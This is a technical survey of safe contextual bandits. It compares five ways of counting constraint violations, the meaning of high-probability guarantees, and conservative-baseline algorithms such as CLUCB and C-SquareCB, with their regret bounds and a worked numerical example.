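# Guarantees on constraint violation in safe contextual bandits: conservative baselines, soft penalties and what each of them limits

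## Contextual bandits, behavioural constraints and what counts as a violation

A contextual bandit is a learning system that repeatedly observes a situation, called the context, picks one action from a list, and sees how that action turned out. It gets no feedback on the actions it didn't pick. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of slot machines finds out what each one pays only by playing it. Such systems choose news articles and phone notifications, and researchers study them for medical treatment. Operators often want the system both to earn a high reward and to keep its behaviour within some limit, even while it is still learning which actions break that limit.

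Two families of methods address this wish. Conservative algorithms keep the system's total reward close to that of a trusted rule already in use, the baseline policy. Penalty methods lower an action's score when the action seems likely to break the limit. How well either family limits violations depends on what counts as a violation, and the literature contains at least five definitions.

### Learning from chosen actions

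Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, illustrate the bandit loop with a doctor who treats many patients in turn. The doctor reads a patient's history and vital signs (the context), prescribes a treatment (the action) and observes the outcome, which is recorded as a number (the reward). The doctor doesn't learn how the same patient would have fared on another treatment. Ordinary supervised learning starts with a complete dataset, but here the doctor's prescriptions determine which data are collected. Even a good treatment produces no data if nobody prescribes it.

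The learner has to try actions of uncertain value (exploration) as well as play the ones that look best so far (exploitation). With too little exploration, it can settle permanently on a bad action. Suppose that three actions give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80, and otherwise give 0. A learner tries each of them once and from then on plays whichever has the best average. With probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 4%, the first action gives a reward and the other two do not. The learner then plays the first action, the worst of the three, forever, because that action's average always stays above zero and the other two averages stay at zero when those actions are never tried again.

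*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) reports that a purely greedy learner fails on almost all instances of linear bandits, in which the expected reward is a weighted sum of an action's features. In contextual bandits, a greedy learner succeeds if the contexts are diverse enough, because their variety leads the learner to try different actions, but it may fail if the contexts vary along only a few dimensions.

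Deployed systems therefore tend to explore on purpose. The simplest method is to make a fixed share of choices at random. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a test with five push messages in which the operators reserved 10% for uniformly random choice. Foster and Rakhlin favour a subtler rule, which makes an action less likely to be chosen the further its predicted reward is below the highest one, and they list documented uses at Uber, Adyen and Expedia. Exploration also raises a question of fairness when the actions are decisions about people. In *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit*, Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) point to lending and drug trials, where exploration sacrifices one person's well-being for the possible benefit of others later.

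A policy is a rule that assigns to each context an action or a set of probabilities over actions. Theorists measure the reward lost during learning by regret, which is the total reward that the best policy in some comparison class would have earned, minus the learner's expected total reward. If regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds T, the average loss per round stays constant. Good algorithms have regret that grows roughly with √T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Ignoring constants, √T regret is about 316 units of reward after 100,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million.

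### Constraints apart from the reward

An action can earn a high reward and still be one the system ought not to take. *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples. A parent may want a film recommender to keep certain films from a child, even though recommending them would earn a high reward. A doctor may want a diagnosis support system to leave out a drug that typically works, because of its effect on the patient's quality of life. The reward may be accurate in both cases, since the child does like the film and the drug does work, so more data on ratings or cure rates would not reveal the objection. The paper therefore treats a behavioural constraint as independent of the reward function.

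The same problem arises in commercial applications. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, mention a recommendation that attracts clicks but makes the customer less likely to come back, and notifications that raise engagement with an app until the user tires of them and opts out. In their formulation, which is now common, each action has a reward and a cost, and the operator sets a threshold for the cost. In what follows, the cost is 1 when an action breaks the constraint and 0 otherwise, so an action's expected cost is its probability of a violation. The budget b is the highest expected cost allowed.

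Balakrishnan and colleagues add up the violations over the whole period of use and call the total "behavioral error". They want the system to avoid certain actions altogether, and they contrast this with conservative bandits, which maintain a minimum overall reward. Their system learns the constraint beforehand from a teacher's examples and then receives no feedback on it, because the parent or doctor may not be around to judge every recommendation. Much of the later work assumes that the learner observes a cost along with each reward. The counts below apply in either case, but a system that never observes its costs cannot compute them itself.

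### A running example

Suppose a system runs for 100,000 rounds with a budget of b = 0.05 and three actions, of which action A is the baseline. For now, the figures are the same in every context to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Policy | Expected reward per round | Probability of a violation | Expected violations in 100,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (baseline) | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 4,000 |
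| C | 0.80 | 0.30 | 30,000 |
| B, with C in 3.8% of rounds | 0.608 | 0.05 | 5,000 |

Someone who knew these numbers could work out the best policy within the budget. B alone leaves 0.01 of the budget unused. Moving a share p of the rounds from B to C raises the expected cost by 0.26p and the expected reward by 0.20p. The budget runs out when 0.26p = 0.01, which gives p = 1/26, or about 3.8%, and an expected reward of 0.60 + 0.20/26, or about 0.608. Mixing C with A instead would allow more of C, about 13.8%, but the expected reward would be only 0.541. No mix of all three can beat the best mix of two, because the problem is a linear programme with one budget and one condition that the probabilities sum to 1, and Pacchiano and colleagues prove that some best policy for such programmes uses at most two actions.

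The learner does not know the table, and learning it uses up part of the budget. With a floor of 10% random choices, each action gets about 3,333 exploratory rounds, which together produce about 1,167 expected violations, 1,000 of them from C. If the learner played the best mix in the remaining 90% of rounds, its expected cost would be 0.057, above the budget. Playing B in those rounds instead would lower this to 0.048.

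A regret figure also tells one little about a constrained system unless a violation figure accompanies it. A system that plays C in every round earns 80,000, about 19,200 more than the best policy within the budget, so its regret against that policy is negative. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, warn that a learner can make its regret small in this way, by playing policies that earn a lot but break the budget.

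### Five ways of counting

The five counts differ mainly in what they average over. The expected cost cₜ of the policy that the learner uses in round t is an average over the contexts that might arrive, the learner's random draw of an action, and the random outcome of that action.

Signed violation is the sum over all rounds of expected cost minus budget, Σ(cₜ − b), so rounds below the budget offset rounds above it. Pandit and colleagues give an example in which the expected cost alternates between ε above the budget and ε below it. The running sum alternates between ε and 0, so it never exceeds ε, even though half of the rounds exceed the budget. In the running example, setting ε to 0.04 gives an expected cost of 0.09 in odd rounds and 0.01 in even ones, and the signed violation after 100,000 rounds is zero.

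One-sided violation fixes this by summing only the excess in rounds above the budget, Σ max{0, cₜ − b}. For the alternating sequence it is εT/2, or 2,000 with these numbers. *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (2026) calls the same sum "positive violation", and Pandit and colleagues call it "cancellation-free".

With costs of 0 and 1, the expected number of violations equals bT plus the signed violation. The alternating sequence therefore produces 5,000 violations in expectation, as many as a steady rate of 0.05 would. The signed violation is the right measure for somebody who cares only about this total, but it doesn't show when the violations happen. Suppose the system plays A for 50,000 rounds and C for the next 8,000. Each round of A is 0.04 below the limit and each round of C is 0.25 above it, so the two blocks cancel. Yet every user who arrives in the second block faces a 30% chance of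 a violation. If the system had drawn A and C at random in the same proportions throughout, the expected total would be the same and the one-sided violation would be zero.

*Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (Ben Yahmed, El Ferchichi et al., 2025) uses the one-sided form because an average constraint does not penalise a strategy that periodically violates the limit and then over-satisfies it. The paper describes such swings as unacceptable in clinical trials and where somebody monitors compliance over a sliding window. It also uses a one-sided measure of regret, so rounds of unusually high reward cannot make up for poor ones.

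A stage-wise constraint is stricter still, because it requires the expected cost to satisfy cₜ ≤ b in every round, so a low cost in one round cannot offset an excess in another. This is equivalent to a one-sided violation of exactly zero. However, theorems on one-sided violation usually allow it to grow with T, but more slowly than T, and the total does not show how the excess is spread across rounds. In the running example, a one-sided violation of 1,000 could come from an expected cost of 0.06 in all 100,000 rounds, or from 4,000 rounds of pure C with every other round within budget.

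Pacchiano and colleagues distinguish two versions of the stage-wise constraint. The looser version requires the policy's expected cost, calculated before the learner draws an action, to be within the budget. The best mix of B and C satisfies this, with an expected cost of 0.05 in every round. The stricter version applies the same limit to the drawn action. The mix then fails in the 3.8% of rounds in which the learner draws C, leaving B alone as the best policy. Pacchiano and colleagues consider the stricter version overly conservative for many applications. In the running example, it lowers total reward by about 769 units and prevents about 3,846 plays of C, which breaks the constraint three times in ten. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what counts as a violation, and the mathematics does not settle it.

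A limit on expected cost can apply to each context separately or to the average over contexts. Suppose that one viewer in five is a child, and that the recommender has a violation probability of 0.21 with children and 0.01 with adults. The average is 0.2 × 0.21 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.05. The policy therefore meets an averaged budget of 0.05 in every round, with a one-sided violation of zero, but shows an unsuitable film to roughly one child in five. Pandit and colleagues say that their main budget is averaged in this way, so even the best policy may exceed it in some contexts, and they give a separate version of their guarantee for budgets that apply context by context. Under an averaged budget, the best policy also concentrates violations where they bring in the most reward, which means on children if they are the viewers who most enjoy the forbidden films.

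When every context has its own limit, the learner can solve a separate small problem for each. Ben Yahmed, El Ferchichi and colleagues show that it can't do this when the limit applies to the aggregate across contexts, at least for their minimum-revenue constraints. The learner must then find out how much worse an action is in each context, not just that it is worse, before it can plan where to give up reward.

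Finally, realised cost is the outcome in a given round, 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. None of the first four counts refers to it. A system whose expected cost is exactly 0.05 in every round and every context complies with the budget, yet it produces about 5,000 violations over 100,000 rounds. If the outcomes are independent, the actual number will fall between about 4,860 and 5,140 in some 95% of runs, and the chance of getting through the first 100 rounds without a violation is about 0.6%. A budget of 0.05 allows an average of one violation in twenty rounds, so an operator who cannot accept 5,000 violations needs a smaller budget or a different kind of constraint.

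The gap between expected and realised cost is wider when costs are a matter of degree. A drug with an average toxicity score of 4 can still exceed a limit of 5 in many patients if patients vary enough. In *Safety by Design*, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026) argue for constraints on realised cost in such settings, especially where the chosen action affects how much outcomes vary, as a higher dose may. In their simulations of 10,000 rounds each, a method that limited only expected cost exceeded the threshold in 24% of rounds at the tightest threshold and 13% at the loosest. Their own method, which limits realised cost, did so in 0.02%. The comparison gives an idea of the size of the difference, though they concede that it is not entirely appropriate because the first method was not meant to limit realised cost. With costs of 0 and 1 the distinction partly disappears, because a rule that allows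 a realised violation with probability at most 0.05 in each round is the same as an expected-cost budget of 0.05.

### What a high-probability guarantee covers

All of these counts involve probabilities that the learner has to estimate, so any guarantee depends on how wrong the estimates can be. Suppose the system has played B 1,000 times and seen 40 violations. The estimate is 0.04, and an ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.028 to 0.052. The upper end is above the budget, so 1,000 trials are not enough to rule out that B exceeds it.

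A confidence set does the same for a whole model. In a linear model, the expected cost of an action in a context is a weighted sum of features, with weights the learner does not know. The confidence set contains every set of weights compatible with the data. It is an ellipsoid around the current estimate, narrow in directions where the learner has many observations and wide where it has few. A cautious learner can then treat an action as safe only if its expected cost is within the budget for every set of weights in the ellipsoid.

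A learner that relies on its set in every round needs a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the set contains the true weights in all rounds. A weaker guarantee covers each round separately, so that for any given round the set contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05 and 100,000 rounds, the set could then be wrong in 5,000 rounds on average, and at least once in practically every run.

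Ben Yahmed, Abeille and colleagues (2026), in *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?*, restate the standard result of the second kind. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the estimated and the true weights, on a scale that gives more weight to well-explored directions, is at most

β = σ√(2 log(1/δ) + d log(1 + T/(dρ))) + √ρ · S

in all T rounds at once. Here σ is the noise level, d the number of features, ρ a small constant that stabilises the estimate and S a known bound on the size of the true weights. The number of rounds enters only through a logarithm under a square root, so covering a long run costs little. An older version, in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011), leads to a regret bound that holds for every T simultaneously, so that nobody has to fix the length of the run in advance.

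A cruder way to achieve the same thing is to make many separate statements and divide the permitted failure probability among them. For a bandit with K actions, T rounds and no contexts, Pacchiano and colleagues allow each statement a failure probability of δ/(4KT). With three actions, 100,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, that is about 4 in 100 million. Because the width of their intervals depends on the square root of a logarithm, they are only about 2.4 times as wide as intervals that may each fail with probability 0.05.

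Textbook confidence intervals would also be unsafe because they assume that nobody used earlier results to decide what to sample next, as a bandit does. An action with unluckily low early results gets fewer trials, so its low estimate stays uncorrected. Estimates from such data can have larger errors than the usual formulas allow for, so the theory requires confidence sets built for data that the learner selects.

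Whether a learner needs valid sets depends on what it has to guarantee. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and colleagues prove that a standard algorithm keeps its regret low with sets too small to be valid if the available actions form a smoothly curved region. On a region with flat sides and corners, they construct a case in which its regret grows in proportion to T. Their positive result concerns only reward. A learner that uses the set to decide which actions are within the budget still needs a valid one, because a set that excludes the true weights can lead it to classify a forbidden action as safe.

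The failure probability δ is easy to misread, especially when it equals the budget. Suppose that, with probability at least 0.95, the expected cost is at most 0.05 in every round. The 0.95 applies to whole runs of the system, so the guarantee should be expected to fail in at most one of twenty independent deployments. In the runs where it holds, the expected cost never exceeds 0.05, but there may still be around 5,000 realised violations. In a run where it fails, the guarantee places no limit on violations, and a system that settled on C would commit 30,000. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 makes such runs rarer but does not reduce the 5,000 violations that the budget permits.

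Papers also use the letter δ differently, which adds to the confusion. Pandit and colleagues write ζ for the failure probability and use δ for the margin by which some policy is sure to stay below the budget. Dragazis and Pacchiano use δ for the tolerated chance of an unsafe outcome in a single round, which works like a budget, and δ′ for the chance that the confidence set is wrong. An operator can reduce δ′ by using wider confidence sets, but the randomness that δ covers would remain even if the learner knew the true weights exactly.

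## Conservative bandits: keeping reward near a trusted baseline

A conservative bandit uses its confidence set to protect reward while it learns. The operator already has a baseline policy with acceptable results and is prepared to lose a fraction α of its reward for the sake of finding something better. Write r(aᵢ) for the expected reward of the action that the learner chose in round i, and r(bᵢ) for that of the action the baseline would have chosen in the same round. The constraint is

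r(a₁) + … + r(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α) · [r(b₁) + … + r(bₜ)] for every round t.

In the running example, the baseline, action A, earns 0.50 per round. With α = 0.1, the learner's expected total must be at least 450 after 1,000 rounds and 45,000 after 100,000. The condition applies after every round, so the learner can't fall below the minimum early and make up the shortfall later. It can, however, use up a surplus. After 50,000 rounds of A, its expected total is 2,500 above the minimum, so it could earn nothing for the next 5,555 rounds and still comply. *Contextual Conservative Interleaving Bandits* (Takemura, 2023) prevents this by requiring that the actions chosen in each round be not much worse than the baseline's. Neither requirement takes the behavioural cost of an action into account.

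### Origin and price of the constraint

The constraint comes from *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016). Their example is a company that wants to test new versions of its web page but needs cash, so it cannot afford to let revenue fall more than 10% below the usual level at any point. Testing alternatives on a tenth of the traffic would respect that limit. But if the two best versions perform similarly, telling them apart may take too long, and stopping early gives up part of the possible gain.

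Their setting has no contexts, only a default action with expected reward μ₀ and K alternatives. They track how far the learner's total reward is above the required minimum and call this amount the budget. This report calls it the "reserve" to distinguish it from the cost budget b. Each round of the default action adds αμ₀ (0.05 in the running example) to the reserve.

The naive method is to play the default action until the reserve can absorb the largest loss that an ordinary bandit algorithm might make over the whole run, and then start to learn. If that loss is √(KT), ignoring constants and logarithms, it is about 447 for two alternatives and 100,000 rounds, so the learner would have to play the default action for about 8,900 rounds first. This method's regret is about 1/(αμ₀) times that of an ordinary bandit, here 20 times.

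Wu and colleagues do better by mixing the two phases. Their algorithm, Conservative UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), keeps a confidence interval for each action's expected reward. In each round, it picks the action whose interval has the highest upper end as the candidate. Before playing the candidate, it adds up the expected rewards of each play so far and the candidate, using the lower end of each action's interval, and checks whether this pessimistic total is above the required minimum. If it isn't, the algorithm plays the default action and the reserve grows. The constraint then adds a term of order K/(αμ₀), up to logarithms, to the usual regret instead of multiplying that regret.

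No algorithm can avoid this price altogether. For reward noise with variance 1, Wu and colleagues prove that any algorithm that keeps its expected total above (1 − α)μ₀T has, on some problem, an expected regret of at least

max { K / (51.5 · αμ₀), √(KT) / 7.2 }.

The second term is the ordinary regret from learning, and the first is the regret due to the conservative constraint. With two alternatives, μ₀ = 0.5 and 100,000 rounds, the first term exceeds the second only when α is below about 0.12%. The lower bound therefore gives no reason to expect the constraint to add much regret at a tolerance of α = 10%.

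The proof uses the constraint only in the last round, so an operator who checks the total only at the end can't get a better worst-case rate than one who checks it throughout. The practical difference can still be large, because a learner that only has to meet the constraint at the end can explore early. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, an algorithm of that kind had very low regret but broke the constraint in the early rounds. They also study rewards chosen by an adversary, where their extra term grows to order K/(αμ₀)², again up to logarithms. They leave open whether this growth comes from the harder setting or from their method.

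### CLUCB round by round

Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, carried the idea over to contexts. Their algorithm is conservative linear UCB, or CLUCB. It assumes the linear model described above and goes through these steps in every round:

1. The learner observes the context and the available actions, including the one that the baseline would choose.
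2. It picks the optimistic action, which is the one with the highest expected reward under the most favourable weights in the confidence set.
3. It looks for the weights in the set that give the lowest total for all the optimistic actions it has played so far plus the new candidate. To this lowest total it adds the known expected rewards of the rounds in which it played the baseline.
4. If the result is at least (1 − α) times the baseline's total up to and including this round, the learner plays the candidate and updates its confidence set with the observed reward. Otherwise it plays the baseline action and leaves the set as it was.

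At first, the learner has to play the baseline until it has enough reward to risk a new action. Suppose α = 0.1, the baseline reward is 0.5 per round, and an untried action gives a reward of 0 in the worst case. If the learner has played only the baseline before round t, it has accumulated 0.5(t − 1) and needs 0.45t by the end of the round. It can try a new action once 0.05t ≥ 0.5, which first happens in round 10, when the nine baseline rounds have yielded exactly the required 4.5. In general, the first trial comes in round 1/α, rounded up, regardless of the baseline reward. If that trial doesn't raise the worst case above 0, the second has to wait until round 20 in this example.

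Using 0 as the worst case assumes that the algorithm cuts its lower bounds off at 0. Wu and colleagues do this, since no expected reward is negative, but CLUCB as published does not. Its first confidence set is the whole ball of weight vectors up to a known length S, which allows an untried action with features of length 1 to have an expected reward of −S. With S = 1 the condition becomes 0.5(t − 1) − 1 ≥ 0.45t, and the first trial moves to round 30. Kazerouni and colleagues assume that all expected rewards are between 0 and 1, so a cut-off at 0 would remove this delay without weakening the guarantee.

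The pace increases later because step 3 revalues all earlier trials with the latest confidence set. Suppose the learner has tried action C 100 times, against a requirement of 45, and the action's lowest plausible reward has risen from 0 to 0.6. At 0, those trials counted as a deficit of 45. They now count for 60, which leaves a surplus of 15, as much as the baseline would build up in 300 rounds.

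### Why the constraint holds

The safety proof has a statistical part and an arithmetical part. The statistical part requires expected reward to be linear in the known features, with fixed weights. The noise must average zero given everything that happened before, and large deviations must be no more likely than under a normal distribution with a known spread σ. The operator must also know upper limits on the lengths of the weight vector and the feature vectors. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the confidence set contains the true weights in every round.

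The rest follows by induction over rounds. Suppose the set contains the true weights. When a candidate passes the check, the total is high enough for every weight vector in the set, including the true one, so the constraint holds after that round. This step requires exact knowledge of the baseline's expected rewards, which appear on both sides of the comparison.

When a candidate action fails the safety check, the learner plays the baseline action. Its total reward then rises by r(bₜ), while the required minimum rises by only (1 − α)r(bₜ), so if the constraint held before the round, it still holds afterwards. Since both totals start at zero, the constraint holds in every round. The proof assumes that a baseline action is always available and that its expected reward is never negative.

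The safety argument does not depend on how the learner picks its candidate action. A learner that proposed actions at random and applied the same check would be just as safe, though it would learn badly. Later work used this freedom to develop better selection rules.

The proof's guarantee applies to expected reward, which can differ from realised reward just as expected cost can differ from realised cost. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) instead constrains the rewards actually received, for uses such as health care and investment, where the harm comes from a shortfall in the actual total.

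### What caution costs in reward

CLUCB's regret has two parts, one from rounds where it plays an optimistic action and one from rounds where it plays the baseline. The optimistic rounds contribute regret of order d√T up to logarithms, as in an ordinary linear bandit, where d is the number of features. Each baseline round adds the gap in expected reward between the best action and the baseline action. If that gap is at most Δₕ and the learner plays the baseline n_T times, the second part is at most n_TΔₕ, so bounding the total regret requires a bound on n_T.

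It stays limited because total uncertainty grows more slowly than profit. In the running example, suppose the learner keeps a separate interval for each action, as in Conservative UCB. For rewards of 0 or 1, a half-width of 2.82/√n after n trials is enough to cover B and C throughout 100,000 rounds with a total failure probability of 0.05. The estimate for C may be too low by one half-width, and the lower end of the interval is another half-width below the estimate. So after n trials of C, the pessimistic valuation is at least 0.80 − 5.64/√n per trial. Since the required reward is 0.45 per trial, these trials reduce the reserve by at most 5.64√n − 0.35n.

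This expression reaches its maximum of about 23 after 65 trials and turns negative after about 260, after which exploring C no longer requires a reserve. For B, whose advantage over the requirement is 0.15, the maximum is about 53. The learner therefore never needs a reserve of more than about 76. Each baseline round adds 0.05 to the reserve, so the learner needs at most about 1,520 baseline rounds out of 100,000. In a run of a million rounds, with intervals widened to match, this maximum would rise only to about 1,740. In the shorter run, the baseline rounds lose at most about 460 units of reward compared with playing C throughout.

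Kazerouni and colleagues use the same mechanism for the linear model. Let rₗ be the lowest expected reward of the baseline in any round, Δₗ the smallest gap between the best action and the baseline's, and m the number of optimistic trials up to and including the one rejected when the learner last played the baseline. They show that, up to a rounding term,

α rₗ · n_T ≤ c · d · √m · log(c′m) − m(Δₗ + α rₗ),

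where c depends on the noise and on the size of the weights, and c′ on δ and the scale of the features. The first term on the right wins while m is small and the second once m is large. The right-hand side thus has a maximum that does not depend on T, and n_T has one too. Their bound on the price of caution is accordingly a constant, whereas the one in Wu and colleagues' theorem contains a logarithm of the run's length.

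The published statement of this result needs a correction. To get n_T from the inequality one has to divide by αrₗ, and the maximum of the right-hand side is itself proportional to 1/(Δₗ + αrₗ). The bound should therefore be

n_T ≤ 1 + 114 d²κ²ℓ² / [α rₗ (Δₗ + α rₗ)],

in which κ combines the noise level with the size of the weights and ℓ is a logarithm. The proof of Theorem 5 in the preprint arrives at this, but the theorem as stated leaves out the factor 1/(αrₗ). Theorem 6, which gives the regret, restores that factor and then counts 1/(Δₗ + αrₗ) twice. The differences are large. With α = 0.1, rₗ = 0.5 and Δₗ = 0, the multiplier on d²κ²ℓ² (apart from the 114) is 20 in the stated Theorem 5, 400 in the corrected bound and 8,000 in Theorem 6. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, mention a typo in Theorem 6 in a footnote,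 and their own restatement of the bound agrees with the corrected form.

Even the corrected bound is too loose to predict how long an operator will wait. For the running example, with one feature per action, a regularisation constant of 1 and δ = 0.05, it allows more than ten million baseline rounds, a hundred times the length of the run, whereas the direct calculation gave 1,520. The theorem does show that the algorithm eventually stops playing the baseline, and how the bound depends on α. If the baseline is already nearly optimal, halving α can quadruple the bound, ignoring the logarithm.

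### When the baseline's reward is unknown

CLUCB assumes the baseline's expected reward is known. Kazerouni and colleagues consider this reasonable for a policy that a company has used for a long time, because its logs provide a good estimate. They add that the weights generally cannot be learned from these logs. The logs cover only the actions the baseline chose, so an estimate of the weights may be precise in a few directions of the feature space and useless in the others.

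For the remaining cases they propose CLUCB2, which estimates the baseline's reward as it runs. Rounds in which the learner played the baseline add the same reward to its total and the baseline's, so after cancelling, a fraction α of that reward remains on the learner's side. The learner may then play a candidate action only if the reward of all optimistic actions, including the candidate, plus α times the reward of the baseline rounds, is at least (1 − α) times the reward the baseline would have received in the optimistic rounds. CLUCB2 checks this condition using the lowest plausible value for everything on the learner's side and the highest for everything on the baseline's side. It also learns from every round, including those in which it plays the baseline.

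The extra uncertainty lengthens the wait before the learner can try a new action. Suppose the confidence set puts the baseline's reward between 0.4 and 0.6, and the worst case for an untried action is again 0. To try that action after n baseline rounds, the learner needs 0.1 × 0.4n ≥ 0.9 × 0.6, which takes 14 rounds instead of nine. CLUCB2 also requires some prior knowledge, because the operator has to supply rₗ, a lower bound on the baseline's expected reward.

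When the baseline's reward is unknown, regret still grows at the same rate in T, but the constant for caution is proportional to 1/(αrₗ)² and no longer shrinks when the baseline is far from optimal. In the running example, where the gap between C and A is 0.3, this factor is 400, compared with 57 when the baseline's reward is known. Wu and colleagues had found a smaller penalty for bandits without contexts, where not knowing the baseline's reward only raises a constant in their bound from 6 to 7.

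### From the first simulation to less cautious algorithms

Kazerouni and colleagues tested CLUCB on simulated problems with 100 actions, each described by four randomly drawn features. The baseline was the tenth-best action and δ was 0.001. They measured how often each algorithm violated the constraint in the first 1,000 rounds, averaged over 1,000 runs. CLUCB never violated it at any α they tried, while the same algorithm without the check violated it in a significant share of rounds, especially for small α. This was a mild test of the guarantee because the linear model was true by construction, the actions and their features stayed the same from round to round, and with δ = 0.001 the theory allows only about one failed run in a thousand. The simulation did confirm that the unconstrained algorithm's early exploration lost enough reward to matter. It also showed that CLUCB mostly followed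 the baseline for a long initial phase.

Garcelon and colleagues asked how much of that delay the constraint requires. In a simulation without contexts, they gave Conservative UCB the true expected rewards for the safety check alone, so that it played the default action only when the constraint required it. Its regret was almost the same as that of an unconstrained algorithm. The ordinary version, which relies on lower bounds, had much higher regret. Most of the extra regret therefore came from loose estimates of how much reward the learner had already earned.

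Their first remedy is to value past trials by the rewards the learner actually received. The sum of those rewards differs from the sum of their expected values only by accumulated noise, which after m trials is of order σ√m, again up to logarithms. CLUCB's estimate through the weight vector has an error of order σ√(dm), so with 100 features the margin for past trials shrinks by a factor of about ten. Only the new candidate still needs a worst case over the confidence set, because it has no reward yet.

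The second remedy changes how the learner chooses an action. CLUCB checks one candidate for safety and plays the baseline if it fails. Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm checks every action and, among those that pass, plays the one with the highest optimistic reward estimate, unless the baseline's reward is higher. It can therefore gather information about another action in rounds where CLUCB would play the baseline. The safety proof carries over unchanged because it doesn't depend on how the learner picks its candidate.

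They generated 70 problems with ten actions, set α to 0.05, ran each problem for a million rounds and reported the one in which their method had the smallest advantage. In that problem, regret fell by 43% with the first change alone, by 12% with the second alone and by more than 51% with both. On linear problems with 30 actions and 100 features, the improvement was 38% in the least favourable case, and nearly all of it came from the second change. In a test of learning a new user's taste, based on ratings of 40 jokes by 19,181 people, regret was less than half of CLUCB's. Their theorem proves only a regret bound of the same order with better constants. They called their algorithm CLUCB2, but it is unrelated to the earlier CLUCB2 for unknown baselines.

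The same paper also relaxes the constraint so that the learner has to meet the minimum only at checkpoints, such as when a manager reviews the figures every few days. Before each choice, the learner checks whether it could still reach the minimum by playing the baseline from the next round until the checkpoint. With a checkpoint every 1,000 rounds, α = 0.1 and a baseline reward of 0.5, it could try new actions that earn nothing for the first 100 rounds, then play the baseline 900 times and earn 450, exactly the minimum. The guarantee would not protect the users or patients in those first 100 rounds, when the total reward stays at zero. If the checkpoints are unpredictable, the learner has to satisfy the constraint in every round.

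Other extensions change what the learner knows or chooses. *Contextual Combinatorial Conservative Bandits* (2019) lets the learner select several items at once and finds that the baseline constraint adds a regret term of order d² times a logarithm of T. In *Stochastic Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2022), the learner knows only the distribution of the context when it acts, not the context itself.

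### Beyond linear models

All of these contextual algorithms require a linear reward. *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) drops that requirement and allows any class of functions that a regression method can learn online, including neural networks. It replaces the reward with a loss between 0 and 1, which the learner tries to minimise. The paper calls this loss a cost, but it is equivalent to a reward with its sign reversed and does not measure behavioural violations. The learner's cumulative expected loss must never exceed (1 + α) times the baseline's.

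For the same α, the loss rule becomes stricter as the baseline improves, so allowing 10% extra loss can be very different from allowing a 10% drop in reward. Suppose α = 0.1 and an untried action has a worst-case loss of 1. If the baseline's reward and loss are both 0.5, either rule first permits the action in round 10. If the baseline has a reward of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1, the reward rule still permits it in round 10, but the loss rule requires 0.1(t − 1) + 1 ≤ 0.11t, which first holds in round 90.

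The first of their two algorithms, C-SquareCB, obtains a predicted loss for each action from the regression method. It then draws a candidate at random by the rule that Foster and Rakhlin favour, which gives actions with worse predictions a lower probability. For general functions there is no convenient confidence set over which to take a worst case. The safety check instead adds up the predicted losses of the past trials and the candidate, the known losses of the baseline rounds, and a safety margin of

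16 √( m · (Reg(m) + log(4/δ)) ).

m is the number of trials so far, and Reg(m) bounds how much the regression method's total squared error exceeds that of the best function in the class. The learner plays the candidate if the sum is at most (1 + α) times the baseline's total loss. The margin works because a regression method with small total error cannot have been far off in most rounds, even though nobody knows which rounds it got wrong.

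The required margin is large even after a single trial: it is 37 when δ = 0.05 and Reg(m) = 1, the smallest value the theory allows. If the baseline has a loss of 0.5 and α = 0.1, each round of baseline play allows 0.05 of extra loss, so covering the margin takes about 740 rounds. Before the first trial, the formula as printed gives a margin of zero because m = 0. The learner could then choose an action in round 1 based on an untrained prediction, which would violate the constraint if the prediction was badly wrong. The proof uses m + 1 instead of m for round 1, and making the same change in the algorithm would fix this problem.

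With K actions, and leaving out terms in log(1/δ), the regret of C-SquareCB is of order √(KT·Reg(T)) for learning, plus K·Reg(T)/[αyₗ(Δₗ + αyₗ)] for staying near the baseline, where yₗ is the baseline's lowest loss. The second term has the same form as the corrected bound for CLUCB, but it grows slowly with T, because Reg(T) grows with log T for the neural networks that Deb and colleagues analyse. Their second algorithm, C-FastCB, uses a logarithmic loss for the regression, and the learning part of its expected regret depends on the total loss of the best policy instead of the number of rounds. That loss is much smaller than the number of rounds when a nearly perfect policy exists.

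Deb and colleagues compared both algorithms with a conservative linear method on six classification datasets. The learner guessed the class of each example, with a loss of 0.01 for a correct guess and 1 for a wrong one, and the baseline always guessed the same class. Over 5,000 rounds, both algorithms had lower regret than the linear method on every dataset. In a separate comparison on four datasets, over 100 runs, they report that both algorithms satisfied the constraint, while the same algorithms without the safety check violated it.

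The theorems do not cover the networks used in these experiments. The proof assumes a width of order T⁵, which for 5,000 rounds is about 3 × 10¹⁸ units per layer, while the experiments used 100. Deb and colleagues also tuned the exploration parameter by trial and left out the random perturbations that the proof relies on. They point out that the width condition is sufficient but not necessary, and show that regret stays low for widths from 10 to 1,000. The evidence that the constraint holds for networks of practical size is therefore experimental, and it comes from tests with a baseline that even a mediocre classifier would soon beat.

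## Whether a reward guarantee limits behavioural violations

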